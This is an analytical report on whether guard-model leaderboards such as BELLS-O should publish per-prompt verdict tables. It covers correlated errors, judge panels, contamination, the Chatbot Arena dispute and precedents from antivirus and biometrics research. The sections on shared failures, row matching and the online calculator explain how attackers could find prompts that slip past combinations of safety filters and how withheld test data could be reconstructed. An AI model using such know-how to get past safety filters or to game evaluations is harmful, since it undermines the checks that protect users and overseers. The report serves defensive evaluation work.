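Item-by-item files have supported research that the leaderboards' maintainers did not plan. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim and colleagues studied more than 350 models, using answers from HELM, the Hugging Face leaderboard and a résumé-screening task. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time. Models from the same company tended to make similar errors, and so did larger and more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

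In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), Shashwat Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes became more alike as the models became more capable. Their measure of similarity allows for the agreement that two models' accuracy alone would produce. Language models acting as judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them.

If guard models follow this pattern, multiplying their separate miss rates will become more misleading as the models improve. The 60% figure does not apply to guard models, though. A guard model can get a harmful prompt wrong only by calling it safe, so two that are both wrong always agree.

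Stored answers can also show how a group vote would have turned out. In *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*, Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested 34 models on 200 multiple-choice radiology questions under six conditions, such as with and without retrieved reference material. They then examined majority votes by four groups of three of these models, using the results they already had.

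Across the four groups and three of the conditions, the group's vote did worse on average than its best member, both on accuracy and on errors that could seriously harm a patient. All three members chose the same wrong option on 5.9% of questions when they worked from memory, and on 6.5% when they had retrieved material. One group combined large models from Meta, Mistral and DeepSeek, but their answers were evidently not independent. With retrieved material, the group got 26 of the 200 questions wrong, and its members were unanimous on 18 of those.

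There are 5,984 ways to choose three models from 34, and the study reports results for four of them. Anyone with the models' stored answers could score the rest without running a model again. The best-scoring combination would need testing on new data, but the full results would show whether the four published combinations were typical.

In *AURA-Eval*, Shang, Androna and colleagues (2026) wanted a panel of three language models to judge how AI agents behave in risky situations. They had five candidates, and compared all ten possible panels on 243 items that people had labelled. One judgement per candidate on each item, 1,215 in total, is enough to score all ten panels. Running each panel from scratch would have taken 7,290 judgements.

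The paper gives results for the four most accurate panels. Unlike the published accuracy figures, the last column of the table counts ties as failures.

| Judges | Accuracy without ties | Ties | Correct out of 243 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78.4% | 12 | 181 |
| GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74.7% | 10 | 174 |
| GPT-5.4, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 | 74.4% | 20 | 166 |
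| GPT-5.4, GPT-4o, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73.8% | 6 | 175 |
| All five judges | 76.5% | 17 | 173 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro alone | 74.1% | none | 180 |

GPT-4o was the least accurate judge on its own, at 63.0%, yet it belongs to the most accurate panel. Picking the three judges with the best individual scores would have produced the second panel. Shang and colleagues also chose that panel, knowing it was less accurate, because it produced fewer ties and more unanimous decisions.

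The paper does not discuss whether a panel is worth using at all. In the last column, the best panel got only one more item right than Gemini did alone, and the chosen panel got six fewer. The case for a panel looks weak on this count, though a tie can be useful if it sends the item to a person. All five judges agreed on 86 items and were right on 84 of them, so an operator could also accept unanimous decisions automatically and review the others.

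The paper also credits vendor diversity because the two most accurate panels each draw on three companies, but this evidence is weaker than the top of the ranking suggests. Two other panels also drew on three companies, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 in place of Claude Opus 4.6. Neither made the top four, so both scored no better than two panels that each contained a pair of OpenAI models. With the individual votes, a reader could score the six missing panels and test whether chance could explain the gap between 181 and 174.

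### The antivirus precedent

Security researchers have used this kind of data to study antivirus software since at least 2009. That year, Ilir Gashi and colleagues published *An Experimental Study of Diversity with Off-the-Shelf AntiVirus Engines*. They ran 1,599 malware samples, which decoy computers had collected over 178 days, through 32 antivirus engines. They used VirusTotal, a service that checks a file with many engines and reports each one's verdict. Detection improved substantially when a system treated a file as malware if either of two engines flagged it.

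In 2011 Peter Bishop and colleagues, including Gashi, reused the same data for *Diversity for Security*. They asked what further engines would add, and how much a group of engines could shorten the time a computer is exposed to malware that its own engine does not yet recognise. They needed no new samples because the first study had kept the results for each sample, not just the detection rates.

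This is a close parallel to combining guard models, and it suggests that verdict tables stay useful after their first purpose. For a buyer, the data have two gaps. The samples were all malware, so the data cover detection but not false alarms, which are the main drawback of adding a second guard model. The researchers also numbered the engines instead of naming them, to avoid a public comparison of commercial products. Readers could learn that a second engine usually helps, but not which one to buy. A guard-model leaderboard that released its verdicts under anonymous column names would have the same limit.

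### Finding errors in the test

Supporters of release also expect outsiders to find mistakes. BELLS-O had two suspicious results, both of which its own authors found and reported.

The small Mistral model's detection rate fell from about 97% to 94% after paraphrasing. That drop understates the effect, because it covers all 1,100 harmful prompts and the team had paraphrased only 380 of them. Three points is about 33 prompts. If all 33 were paraphrased ones, the detection rate on the paraphrased prompts fell by about nine points. An outsider who saw only the 97% could not have told whether the test was biased or the guard model was very good.

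The other concerns Claude Haiku 4.5, which helped build the test and was also tested as a guard model. For most harm categories, Haiku cut a pool of about 60 machine-written prompts to 40, and Waibl and colleagues picked 30 of those. In the finished test, Haiku detected 77.4% of the machine-written prompts and 57.8% of the rest, a gap of 19.6 points. The gap was 12.2 points for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the median across all 24 systems was 2.8. The researchers say they cannot rule out that Haiku favoured prompts that are easy for Claude models to detect.

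Outsiders can test the suspicion a little further with the team's breakdown by origin. "The rest" combines 300 prompts that the team wrote with 420 from existing collections, and the team's own prompts were harder for all 24 systems. When only the existing collections are used for comparison, Haiku's gap shrinks to 8.2 points, still the largest of any system. Sonnet's shrinks to 2.9, slightly less than the 3.8 of both ministral-3b and OpenAI's moderation service. The evidence for the suspicion is therefore stronger for Haiku than for Sonnet. This comparison is still imperfect, because contamination may have made the public prompts unusually easy for some guard models.

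Differences in subject also complicate the comparison between machine-written prompts and the others. For ethical reasons, the team wrote no prompts about harm to minors, so 70 of the 100 in that category are machine-written. Guard models detect this category most easily on average, and it makes up 18% of the machine-written prompts but only 4% of the others. A system that detects prompts in this category 20 points more often than the rest would show a gap of about 2.8 points for this reason alone, as large as the median gap.

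The imbalance in subjects can't account for Haiku's full 19.6-point gap. Even if Haiku caught every prompt about harm to minors and none of the others, the imbalance would produce a gap of only about 14 points. No one can tell from the published averages how much of the gap it explains. If the data had one row per prompt, marked by origin and category, anyone could compare machine-written prompts with others on the same subject.

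Raw replies would also help outsiders find mistakes in the software that turns replies into verdicts. When Waibl and colleagues compared their results with the run six months earlier, they traced most of the larger changes to their own scoring rules and settings. A change in how the software read ThinkGuard's replies raised its detection rate on the input test by 9.0 points, more than the gap between first and sixteenth place among the 24 systems. Gemini 2.5 Flash gained 3.9 points for the same reason.

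Comparing the two sets of results revealed these differences. A vendor whose product lost nine points because of a scoring rule would have a strong reason to look for the problem, but it would need to see how the maintainer had read each reply. Vendors would presumably report only the errors that hurt their scores, so their complaints would be a biased check, but buyers and rival vendors could look for the errors that helped.

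### Wrong labels look like joint misses

Labelling errors matter more for combinations than for single guard models. If a maintainer labels a harmless prompt as harmful, accurate guard models will all pass it, and the verdict table will show a joint miss for every combination of them. A few such prompts barely affect one model's detection rate, but they can make up a large part of a good pair's joint misses.

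In the BELLS-O output test, Ministral-3b missed 39 of the 1,000 harmful answers. GPT-5.2 caught 31 of those, leaving eight that both missed. If four of the eight were harmless answers mislabeled as harmful, the pair's true joint miss rate would be about half the measured one. The labeling errors would also make the two models' weaknesses look more alike than they are.

Wrong labels also seem most likely in that test. One author checked 200 of the 1,000 harmful answers by hand, while two authors approved every prompt in the input test. The labels on the eight answers may be correct, but someone should read those answers before a buyer relies on the number.

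A verdict table makes such items easy to find, because a reader can sort the rows by how many systems failed. Wind and colleagues ranked their radiology questions similarly. On each of the 15 worst, more than half of the 34 models chose an answer that could seriously harm a patient. All 34 got the top question wrong. The researchers treat these 15 questions as hard cases that future systems should handle. They also had a second radiologist, who was not an author and did not see the first one's labels, label which answers would be dangerous.

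Verdicts alone are enough to find the suspicious rows, but a person has to read the text to tell a wrong label from a real weakness. The text is also what critics of release most want to keep from attackers. If CeSIA published the verdicts with row numbers that match its gated datasets, the researchers it approves could check the labels behind every joint miss.

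## The case for publishing summary scores only

A maintainer who starts with summary scores can release more later, but nobody can recall prompts once people have copied them. Maintainers who hold data back also have other concerns. Prompts and answers can themselves be harmful, and a list of prompts that several guard models miss would show attackers where defences are weak. Vendors tune their products to whatever is public. Buyers may also choose one combination over another because of differences that are due to chance.

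The concerns about harmful text and tuning apply mostly to the prompts, and attackers would learn most from seeing prompts and verdicts together. If the verdict table replaces each prompt with a number, only the concern about chance differences still applies in full. A maintainer could therefore accept most of the case for secrecy and still publish the verdicts.

### Harmful prompts and answers

CeSIA's output dataset is the clearest case for withholding text. Waibl and colleagues consider it the most sensitive of their four datasets because it contains 1,000 harmful answers. A reader learns very little from a request for dangerous instructions, but may get the instructions themselves from an answer. The team also had a language model paraphrase the answers, which removed some of the original hedges, so the final text can be more harmful than the first draft.

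It is hard to tell how much damage the answers could do, because the team did not check whether their harmful claims are correct, which was outside its expertise. The model that wrote the first drafts is also available on Hugging Face, so someone who wants such answers can produce new ones without CeSIA's file.

The case for hiding plain harmful requests is weaker than the case for hiding jailbreak prompts, which also contain a disguise that an attacker could reuse. Of the 1,100 harmful prompts in CeSIA's input set, 420 came from existing collections. MLCommons, a consortium that builds AI benchmarks, has published 1,200 test prompts across twelve hazard categories, including indiscriminate weapons and child sexual exploitation. It hides other prompts to stop developers from training on them, and does not cite their content as a reason.

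Since a verdict table can leave out the text, this concern gives a maintainer no reason to withhold verdicts.

### Lists of shared failures

Granite Guardian and PolyGuard-Qwen both miss about 54 of the harmful prompts on the BELLS-O input test. If CeSIA published the prompts and verdicts together, anyone could find those prompts and try them on a product that uses this pair. An attacker who had only the verdicts would learn how many prompts get past both models, but not which ones.

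That number is still somewhat useful to an attacker who knows which guard models a company runs. Each extra column that researchers want would make the table more revealing. If every row shows a harm category or a jailbreak technique, attackers can see what kind of prompt tends to get past a whole combination. Leaderboards already publish such breakdowns for single guard models, so the new information would be where the models' failures overlap.

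Replacing the text of the prompts with numbers does not hide every prompt. Someone could run the public collections through several downloadable guard models and match the patterns of verdicts to rows in the table. This might recover the text of some of the 420 borrowed prompts. That person would learn nothing new about the models they had run, but they could find out which prompts commercial products, which are harder to test, get wrong. A maintainer worried about this could leave the borrowed prompts out of the table, though this would make the sample smaller.

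### Tuning to the test

The usual reason for hiding test prompts is contamination. In *Assessing GenAI Security Solutions in the Wild with PINT*, a webinar announcement, Lakera claims that every public benchmark for prompt injection is already contaminated. It says a detector can score 99% on a public dataset and still be a poor defence.

Lakera therefore does not publish the dataset for its benchmark, the Prompt Injection Test (PINT). The set has 3,007 English inputs, including attacks, ordinary chat messages, long documents and harmless texts that resemble attacks. Lakera does publish the results, the notebook that runs the test and usage examples. Researchers can ask for access to the inputs. The company has a procedure for replacing the dataset if vendors start tuning to it.

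Lakera's own product, Lakera Guard, competes on this test. Lakera describes PINT as neutral and promises never to train Lakera Guard directly on the inputs. However, some of the attacks come from Lakera's own database. If the product has learned from other entries in that database, it could have an advantage without Lakera breaking its promise. Readers can't tell from the overall scores whether it does. If each verdict were published with the source of its prompt, they could check whether Lakera Guard does unusually well on Lakera's own attacks compared with other products, without seeing the text of any prompt.

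Scale AI's *Scale's SEAL Research Lab Launches Expert-Evaluated LLM Leaderboards* (2024) introduced rankings of general language models on datasets that the company promised to keep "private and unpublished". Scale said that nobody could game these datasets, but a developer whose model runs on its own servers can log the prompts during a test. For this reason, SEAL by default admits a model only the first time its developer encounters the prompts. Scale makes exceptions for some major launches, greys out those models and notes the risk. It publishes its methods and some findings alongside the rankings, and in 2024 it planned to have outside organisations review its work. A later copy of the leaderboard page describes a mix of private and open-source datasets and keeps the first-encounter rule.

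The first-encounter rule would be awkward for a guard-model leaderboard. Vendors update their products, as Lakera apparently did between the two BELLS-O runs, so buyers need new tests. If the maintainer wrote new prompts for each updated product, it would also have to run every other guard model on them. Otherwise, nobody could count joint misses.

Scale also prepares training data for AI developers, as the newsletter article *Private Benchmarks for Fairer Tests* points out. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) accepts that private datasets reduce contamination but warns that a company that both prepares training data and ranks models may produce biased rankings. For example, a customer's training data could resemble the test without repeating any of its prompts, and outsiders can't compare the two if both are private.

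Releasing verdicts without the prompts gives vendors much less to tune to, since a guard model can't learn from row numbers. A vendor with the prompts in its logs might match some of them to rows and see which of its answers the maintainer marked wrong. But that vendor can already read the prompts and judge most of the answers itself.

### AILuminate's undisclosed evaluators

MLCommons' benchmark, AILuminate, grades chatbots on how often they give harmful answers, and uses a combination of guard models and general language models to judge those answers. In *AILUMINATE*, Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025) name several guard models they considered, including Llama Guard, WildGuard and ShieldGemma, but do not disclose which models they chose, what data they used to fine-tune them or how the combination reaches a decision. MLCommons' *Robust Assessment Standard* adds only that the combination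 consists of open safety models that MLCommons fine-tuned.

This secrecy makes sense because a developer who knew the exact group could place a copy of it behind a chatbot and block every answer the group would mark as harmful. The chatbot would then get a perfect score even if some of its remaining answers were harmful. Leaderboards such as BELLS-O don't have this problem, because they compare each guard model's verdict with a label fixed in advance and use no automatic judge that a vendor could copy.

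The secrecy also prevents readers from resolving an apparent contradiction in the paper. In the main text, Ghosh and colleagues say they designed the group to let few harmful answers through, and that it therefore has a high rate of marking safe answers as unsafe. In a questionnaire at the end, they say it reliably achieves a low rate of this error. They may have used different standards for "high" and "low", or one of the statements may be wrong. Anyone with the group's verdicts and the matching human labels could calculate the rate without seeing the text.

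Ghosh and colleagues describe 24,000 English prompts, half for practice and half for the official test. MLCommons publishes a tenth of the practice set, supplies the rest on request and keeps the official set confidential. It also holds prompts in reserve, which it can rotate into the official test to check whether developers have tuned to the old ones.

The documentation also describes the public prompts inconsistently. The paper and the release announcement call them part of the practice set, while MLCommons' *Technical Users* calls them a sample of the official test. The first description is almost certainly right, because otherwise MLCommons would have published a tenth of its secret test. Outsiders can't confirm this without the official prompts.

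| Benchmark | What it tests | What the maintainer withholds | What it releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEAL | General language models | Prompts in its private datasets | Rankings, methods and selected findings |
| PINT | Prompt-injection detectors | 3,007 inputs, though researchers can ask for access | Results, test notebook and examples |
| AILuminate | Chatbots | 12,000 official prompts; the evaluator models and their decision rule | Overall and category grades; test software; 1,200 prompts, with 10,800 more on request |

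Besides secrecy, MLCommons relies on rules that discourage developers from using techniques that raise the score without making the chatbot correspondingly safer. If a developer breaks these rules, MLCommons can revoke the right to use its trademarks and permanently ban the system.

### Small differences between combinations

The main objection to releasing verdicts without text is that buyers may read too much into small differences. Buyers who search hundreds of pairs will tend to pick one that scored well by luck. Vendors could do the same search for advertising, trying partners and voting rules until a combination makes their product look good.

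A maintainer can prevent some of this by publishing coarse results. AILuminate has five grades, which Ghosh and colleagues intend for nontechnical readers deciding, for example, whether to buy a system. A chatbot gets "Good" if its rate of harmful answers is between 0.5 and 1.5 times that of a reference system, so chatbots at 1.0 and 1.4 times the reference rate get the same grade. Boundaries between grades remain a problem, and Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that the error in one result can span several grades.

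Without the verdicts, however, buyers can still combine guard models, but only by picking the two highest scorers or multiplying the separate miss rates. Even an uncertain count of shared misses is a better guide than the multiplied rate, which was several times too low for all ten BELLS-O pairs. Buyers can also misread summary scores, for example by preferring Granite Guardian to PolyGuard-Qwen over a 0.2-point gap. Waibl and colleagues address this by publishing intervals and significance tests, and a maintainer could do the same for combinations.

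The objection is stronger for false positives. The leading BELLS-O systems produce so few that a buyer who picked the pair with the fewest would mostly be choosing by luck.

### Unequal access to leaderboard data

A maintainer who withholds data from the public may still give some vendors more of it than others. This was the subject of a 2025 dispute about Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard where users enter a prompt and vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied about two million of these comparisons, covering 243 models. They estimated that Google had received 19.2% of the data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, had received 29.7% between them.

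Singh and colleagues also found that Meta had tested 27 private variants before releasing Llama 4. A developer who tests many variants and publishes only the best score gets a higher score partly by luck. In a separate experiment, raising the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70% increased its win rate on a related test from 23.5% to 49.9%. Singh and colleagues recommended that the maintainer publish every score, including those of private variants, and limit how many variants each developer can test at once.

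Eight of the 13 researchers work at Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard. They disclose this and explain that they started the study after one of Cohere's models seemed to appear in fewer comparisons than proprietary models did.

The maintainer, then called LMArena and now Arena, replied that any developer could test as many variants as its capacity allowed. It said large companies submitted more because they built more models, and that Cohere itself had tested nine unreleased models since January 2025. Arena estimated that testing 50 variants would raise a score by about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and that the gain would shrink as new votes came in. Under the standard Elo formula, an 11-point lead means winning about 51.6% of comparisons instead of 50%. Arena also rejected the training experiment as evidence about its leaderboard, because the experiment used 500 fixed questions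 and a language model as the judge. It promised to mark retired models and to label some scores as provisional.

Part of the dispute is about definitions. Arena objected to a figure of 8.8% for open models and put their share at 40.9%. Singh and colleagues' figure of 8.9% covers only fully open-source models, and adding their figure for open-weight models gives 38.6%. The two sides still disagree widely about how much private testing raises scores. But Arena agrees that large developers submit more variants and confirms that it shows the best models more often, which gives their developers more data.

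According to The Decoder, the maintainer also argues that it is good if testing and data help developers match the preferences of millions of people. This is reasonable for a leaderboard that constantly receives new prompts from users, but on a fixed test of guard models the same tuning would be contamination.

Guard-model leaderboards can also unintentionally give some vendors more access to the test prompts than others. Waibl and colleagues ran downloadable models on a rented processor, so the models' developers saw none of the test prompts. They reached closed models through the companies' own services, so those companies could have logged every prompt. Withholding the dataset from the public does not remove this advantage. Google DeepMind (2026) describes a possible remedy, a protected computing environment that hides the test prompts from the model's owner and the model from the evaluator.

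Singh and colleagues could examine Chatbot Arena in such detail because the maintainer had published individual results. Nearly all of their two million comparisons came from public files. When users questioned Llama 4's score in April 2025, the maintainer released more than 2,000 individual results for public review, according to a statement that Willison (2025) quotes. The maintainer added that Meta should have made clear that it had customised the tested version to please human voters. Outsiders could not have done a comparable check with only average scores.

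## The case for partial or controlled release

A maintainer that withholds the harmful text can still publish verdicts, or counts based on them. It could also share the full results only with approved applicants, or release them after the test is no longer in use. The table compares five forms of release, with sizes for the BELLS-O input test.

| Form of release | Combinations a buyer can compare | What it reveals | Upkeep |
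|---|---|---|---|
| Discordant counts for every pair | Any pair; larger groups only within a range | How often each pair fails together | 1,104 counts after each run |
| Verdict table without prompts, rows shuffled | Any group under any voting rule | Every system's verdict on each unnamed prompt; people who hold the prompts can match some rows | One new file after each run |
| Online calculator | Any group and rule that the calculator accepts | One rate per query, and eventually all the counts if nothing limits the queries | A working website, plus any limits on its use |
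| Gated access to full results | Any group, with other thresholds and corrected labels, for approved applicants | Everything, to those applicants | Reading applications and enforcing the terms |
| Release after the test is retired | Any group, but of older versions | Everything, to everyone, after a delay | A new test set for each cycle |

Discordant counts would take the least work to release. Waibl and colleagues already publish them for ten pairs on the input test, and could presumably produce them for the other 266 pairs from the same files. The other forms of release matter to buyers who want to combine three or more guard models or try different thresholds.

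### Counting patterns instead of listing prompts

Three guard models can produce eight patterns of verdicts on a prompt, from all three flagging it to all three missing it. A voting rule depends only on the verdicts, so it makes the same decision on every prompt with the same pattern. A buyer can therefore calculate the rule's detection rate from the number of prompts with each pattern, without knowing which prompts they were.

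The pair counts for Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B, gpt-oss-120b and ministral-3b aren't enough to calculate exactly how many harmful prompts all three miss, but the number is between 8 and 23. The table uses an assumed value of 15, from which the other seven counts can be calculated by subtraction.

| Qwen3Guard | gpt-oss-120b | ministral-3b | Harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| flags | flags | flags | 966 |
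| flags | flags | misses | 38 |
| flags | misses | flags | 32 |
| misses | flags | flags | 7 |
| flags | misses | misses | 8 |
| misses | flags | misses | 16 |
| misses | misses | flags | 18 |
| misses | misses | misses | 15 |

If one flag is enough to block, the group stops every prompt outside the last row, or 1,085 of 1,100 (98.6%). A majority vote stops only the prompts in the top four rows, 1,043 (94.8%), which is one fewer than Qwen3Guard stops alone. A buyer could also block a prompt whenever Qwen3Guard flags it or both of the others do, which stops 1,051 (95.5%).

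These eight counts give the detection rate for all 256 ways to assign "block" or "allow" to the eight patterns. Calculating the false-positive rate takes another eight counts, from the harmless prompts. A majority vote in this group would wrongly block at most one of the 300 harmless prompts, because Qwen3Guard flagged none of them and gpt-oss-120b flagged one.

Pattern counts are not enough to simulate a cascade or to work out the delay of a parallel pair.

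To cover every group of up to three systems on the BELLS-O input test, a maintainer would have to publish the number of misses for each of the 24 systems and the number of joint misses for each of the 276 pairs and 2,024 groups of three. That makes 2,324 numbers for the harmful prompts and as many for the harmless ones. Publishing a count of each verdict pattern across all 24 systems would protect much less, because the list would contain the same information as the shuffled verdict table, and many patterns would presumably occur for only one prompt.

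### Matching rows to prompts

People can still match shuffled rows to prompts by the pattern of verdicts in each row. CeSIA's approved applicants could try this with every prompt, including those that don't come from public collections.

Rerunning the openly available guard models would be cheap. The team ran ten of the 24 systems on rented processors, and at the batch prices Waibl and colleagues report, one pass of the input test through all ten costs about nine cents. Detection rates for five of the ten varied by less than 0.1 points over five runs, so a new run with the same settings should produce nearly the same columns.

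A row is easier to match to its prompt when its pattern is unusual. With results from only Qwen3Guard and Granite Guardian, 1,015 harmful prompts look the same because both models flag them. Both models miss another 47, Granite Guardian alone misses 29, and Qwen3Guard alone misses nine. A prompt that only Qwen3Guard misses could therefore match any of nine rows, and a column for harm category would probably reduce that to one or two. The prompts on which guard models disagree are the easiest to match and also matter most for choosing a combination.

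A match would also reveal the verdicts of hosted systems, but someone who has the BELLS-O prompts can usually get those by running the prompts through the systems. At the reported prices, doing this once for 12 of the 14 hosted systems costs about $2.25 in total. It doesn't work for products whose quotas are too small to run every prompt, or for versions that vendors have since changed or withdrawn.

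A maintainer still worried about matching could leave the harm category out of the table and separately publish counts by category for pairs of models. Buyers could not compare groups of three or more within a category, but the rows would be harder to identify.

### An online calculator

A calculator suits buyers who don't want to work with a data file. The buyer picks some guard models and a voting rule, and the page returns the combination's detection and false-positive rates, with intervals. CeSIA already runs an interactive leaderboard, so it could add a calculator there.

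A calculator that answers every query reveals the same counts as a verdict table, even though it looks more private. A group of three guard models takes seven queries: one for each model, one for each pair and one for all three, with a prompt counted as blocked if any model flags it. Multiplying each miss rate by 1,100 gives the number of prompts missed, and subtraction then gives the count for each of the eight verdict patterns. A short script could query all 2,324 groups of up to three models.

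If the calculator accepts any rule the user can write, the script can recover the whole shuffled table for the harmful prompts. It would query the number of prompts that match the start of a pattern, then extend the pattern one system at a time. With 24 systems and at most 1,100 different patterns, this would take about 26,400 queries.

Rounding hides the exact counts only if it is coarse. One prompt is worth 0.09 percentage points, so a rate with one decimal place usually reveals the exact count. A whole percentage point covers about eleven prompts. Rounded to whole points, one of the ten BELLS-O pairs would score 98%, four would score 97%, four 96% and one 95%. Buyers would lose little, since a test of this size can't reliably separate pairs less than a point apart. Someone who compared many overlapping groups could still narrow down some of the counts.

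A calculator has one advantage over a file, because the maintainer can make buyers choose a combination on one half of the prompts and measure it on the other. Buyers could search the first half freely but would each get only a few queries on the second.

### Waiting until the test is retired

*ClawProBench* (2026), which presents a benchmark for AI agents, recommends that maintainers delay releasing test scenarios or rotate them, and retire those that have leaked or become too easy. Once a test no longer affects any ranking, vendors have little reason to tune to it, and the maintainer can publish prompts and verdicts together.

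The results are old by then, but they may still be useful. When Waibl and colleagues compared their input results with a run from about six months earlier, 17 of 22 systems were within two points of their previous detection rate, even though the team had changed some scoring rules and settings. A six-month-old verdict table would therefore have described most of these systems fairly well, but it would have misled a buyer about GPT-5.2, which lost 4.3 points for reasons the team could not identify. A guard model can also keep the same detection rate while missing different prompts, which would change its joint misses with every other system.

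Waiting until the test is retired also would not make the 1,000 harmful answers in CeSIA's output set less dangerous, so the maintainer would still have to remove them or keep them under gated access.

### What a usable file contains

A verdict table is of little use to a buyer who can't tell what each verdict stands for. A release should include at least the following.

- The version of each guard model, the company that served it, the settings and the date of the run. Waibl and colleagues warn that fixing a model's name does not fix the software and hardware behind it. ShieldGemma-2B's detection rate on the input test fell by 6.5 points when the team explicitly set its temperature, which controls randomness, to zero.

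- The threshold, or the rule for turning labels into verdicts. A file that keeps the original labels, such as Qwen3Guard's "Controversial", lets the buyer decide how to count them.

- The harm category of each prompt. A bank and a children's game have different traffic, and with this column each can give more weight to the categories it cares about. If the maintainer leaves the column out to prevent matching, counts by category are the next best thing.

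- An identifier for prompts that share a base request, such as the versions of each request (up to nine) in CeSIA's own jailbreak set. The input and output tests should use the same identifiers, so that buyers can match their rows.

- A code for "no verdict", with the reason.

The identifiers should be random numbers. CeSIA's software already gives each prompt a stable identifier, but publishing it would let anyone with access to the gated dataset look up the prompt's text. A maintainer might want this so that approved researchers can check suspicious labels, but it should be a deliberate choice.

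Publishing the extracted labels is also safer than publishing the raw replies, because a guard model that explains its decision may repeat the harmful prompt. Raw files can also contain material that nobody meant to publish. *ClawProBench* lists what to remove, including login traces, local file paths and details of the provider's configuration. It also recommends a public log of repairs made after the test was frozen. On a guard-model leaderboard, readers could use such a log to see why a verdict changed between two versions of the file.

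### When a guard model gives no verdict

Missing verdicts can change a combination's rates by more than the gap between most leading systems. On the BELLS-O input test, gpt-oss-20b gave no verdict on 19.7% of prompts, the highest share of any system.

CeSIA's own jailbreak set shows the effect more exactly, because Waibl and colleagues report how many harmful and harmless prompts each system scored. gpt-oss-20b gave a verdict on 4,213 of 5,507 harmful prompts and 835 of 899 harmless ones. Of the prompts it scored, it flagged 70.0% of the harmful ones (about 2,949) and 6.1% of the harmless ones (about 51). If a missing verdict means "block", the other 1,294 harmful prompts and 64 harmless ones also count as flagged.

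The table compares these results with those of an invented pair of guards, where a flag from either guard is enough to block a prompt. Guard A always gives a verdict, but guard B gives none on 18 of 100 harmful prompts and 4 of 100 harmless ones. When both give a verdict, at least one guard flags 79 of the 82 harmful prompts and 2 of the 96 harmless ones. When B gives none, A flags 13 of the 18 harmful prompts and passes all 4 harmless ones.

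| Missing verdict | gpt-oss-20b, detection | gpt-oss-20b, false positives | Invented pair, detection | Invented pair, false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt left out | 70% | 6% | 96% | 2% |
| Counts as "block" | 77% | 13% | 97% | 6% |
| Counts as "allow" | 54% | 6% | 92% | 2% |

Leaving out the prompts makes the pair look better than it could be in use. It seems to detect 96% of harmful prompts with 2% false positives, but a buyer would get either 97% detection with 6% false positives or 92% detection with 2%.

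The published rates don't show how large this effect is for real pairs. GPT-5.2 gave a verdict on every prompt in the same jailbreak set and missed 15.6% of the harmful ones. If a buyer adds gpt-oss-20b, treating its missing verdicts as "block" rather than "allow" could change the pair's detection rate by anything from zero to 15.6 points, depending on how many of GPT-5.2's misses are prompts on which gpt-oss-20b gave no verdict. If each row of the released data recorded whether the model gave a verdict, a buyer could count these prompts and also try sending such prompts to a third guard model.

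The reason for a missing verdict matters because maintainers could reasonably score the same event differently. BELLS-O counts a block by the provider as a "harmful" verdict but excludes a refusal that the model writes itself. Anthropic's safety classifier sometimes stops a request, which counts as a block. With these blocks counted, Claude Sonnet 4.6 has a false-positive rate of 14.4% on harmless prompts in the jailbreak tests, compared with 3.5% if they were excluded.

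The files from the jailbreak runs don't record why Anthropic's service stopped a request, so the team identified blocks by their empty replies. For another 44 jailbreak prompts, a service returned nothing, most likely because it had rejected the prompt for safety reasons. A file with separate codes for provider blocks, written refusals, errors and unreadable replies would let buyers apply their own system's rule.

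### Can a buyer get the BELLS-O data?

CeSIA's gated access is a form of controlled release, but its terms fit researchers better than buyers. Applicants for the datasets need a research purpose, and CeSIA asks anyone who wants to use the software commercially to contact it for a separate licence.

A company testing filters for its customer-service chatbot will not sell the results and might honestly describe the work as research. But it is choosing a part for a commercial product, so it is safest to assume it needs CeSIA's permission. A public university choosing a filter for its own students has a stronger claim to be noncommercial. It is less clear whether a company's safety team that plans to publish its findings would qualify.

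These terms conflict with the benchmark's stated aim. Waibl and colleagues describe it as "a vendor-neutral basis for selecting safeguards under real deployment constraints", and many people who select safeguards for deployment work for companies. The terms also do not clearly exclude vendors, since a vendor's research team could presumably state a research purpose too.

CeSIA could solve most of this without opening the datasets by publishing a verdict table under a licence that allows commercial use. Companies could then compare combinations without applying for anything. Only those who wanted to read the prompts or add a new guard model would still need access to the datasets.

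### Biometric scores

Biometrics researchers have shared this kind of data for years. Their systems compare two face or fingerprint images and produce a similarity score. Combining systems, which the field calls fusion, may help if they make different mistakes, so researchers need scores from several systems for the same people.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) offers such a collection, called BSSR1. It contains raw scores from two face recognition systems from about 2002 and one fingerprint system from about 2004 (NIST, 2017). The accompanying document, *Biometric Scores Set 1*, describes three parts and suggests a use for each in fusion studies.

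One part of the dataset has face and fingerprint scores for the same 517 people, so a researcher can see whether the people whom a face system fails to recognise also cause errors in the fingerprint system. Another has scores for two fingers from each of 6,000 people. The part most like a verdict table has scores from two face recognition systems for the same 3,000 people. Researchers can study all these combinations without seeing any faces or fingerprints.

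The scores remained useful long after the systems were out of date. *To Impute or Not* (Dale, Singer and colleagues, 2023) used BSSR1 to study how to fill in missing scores when combining systems. *On Missing Scores in Evolving Multibiometric Systems* (2024) describes an earlier experiment in which Nandakumar and colleagues randomly removed 5%, 10% and 25% of the data to test how well their method worked without it. Someone with a guard-model verdict table could run the same kind of experiment on missing verdicts.

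Biometrics also has a standard file format for sharing statistics about scores that will be combined, set out in ISO's *Information technology — Biometric calibration, augmentation and fusion data* (2010), which ISO confirmed again in 2026. The standard covers only the data and leaves open how to combine the scores. A similar format for guard models could cover verdicts and missing-verdict codes and leave the voting rule to the buyer.

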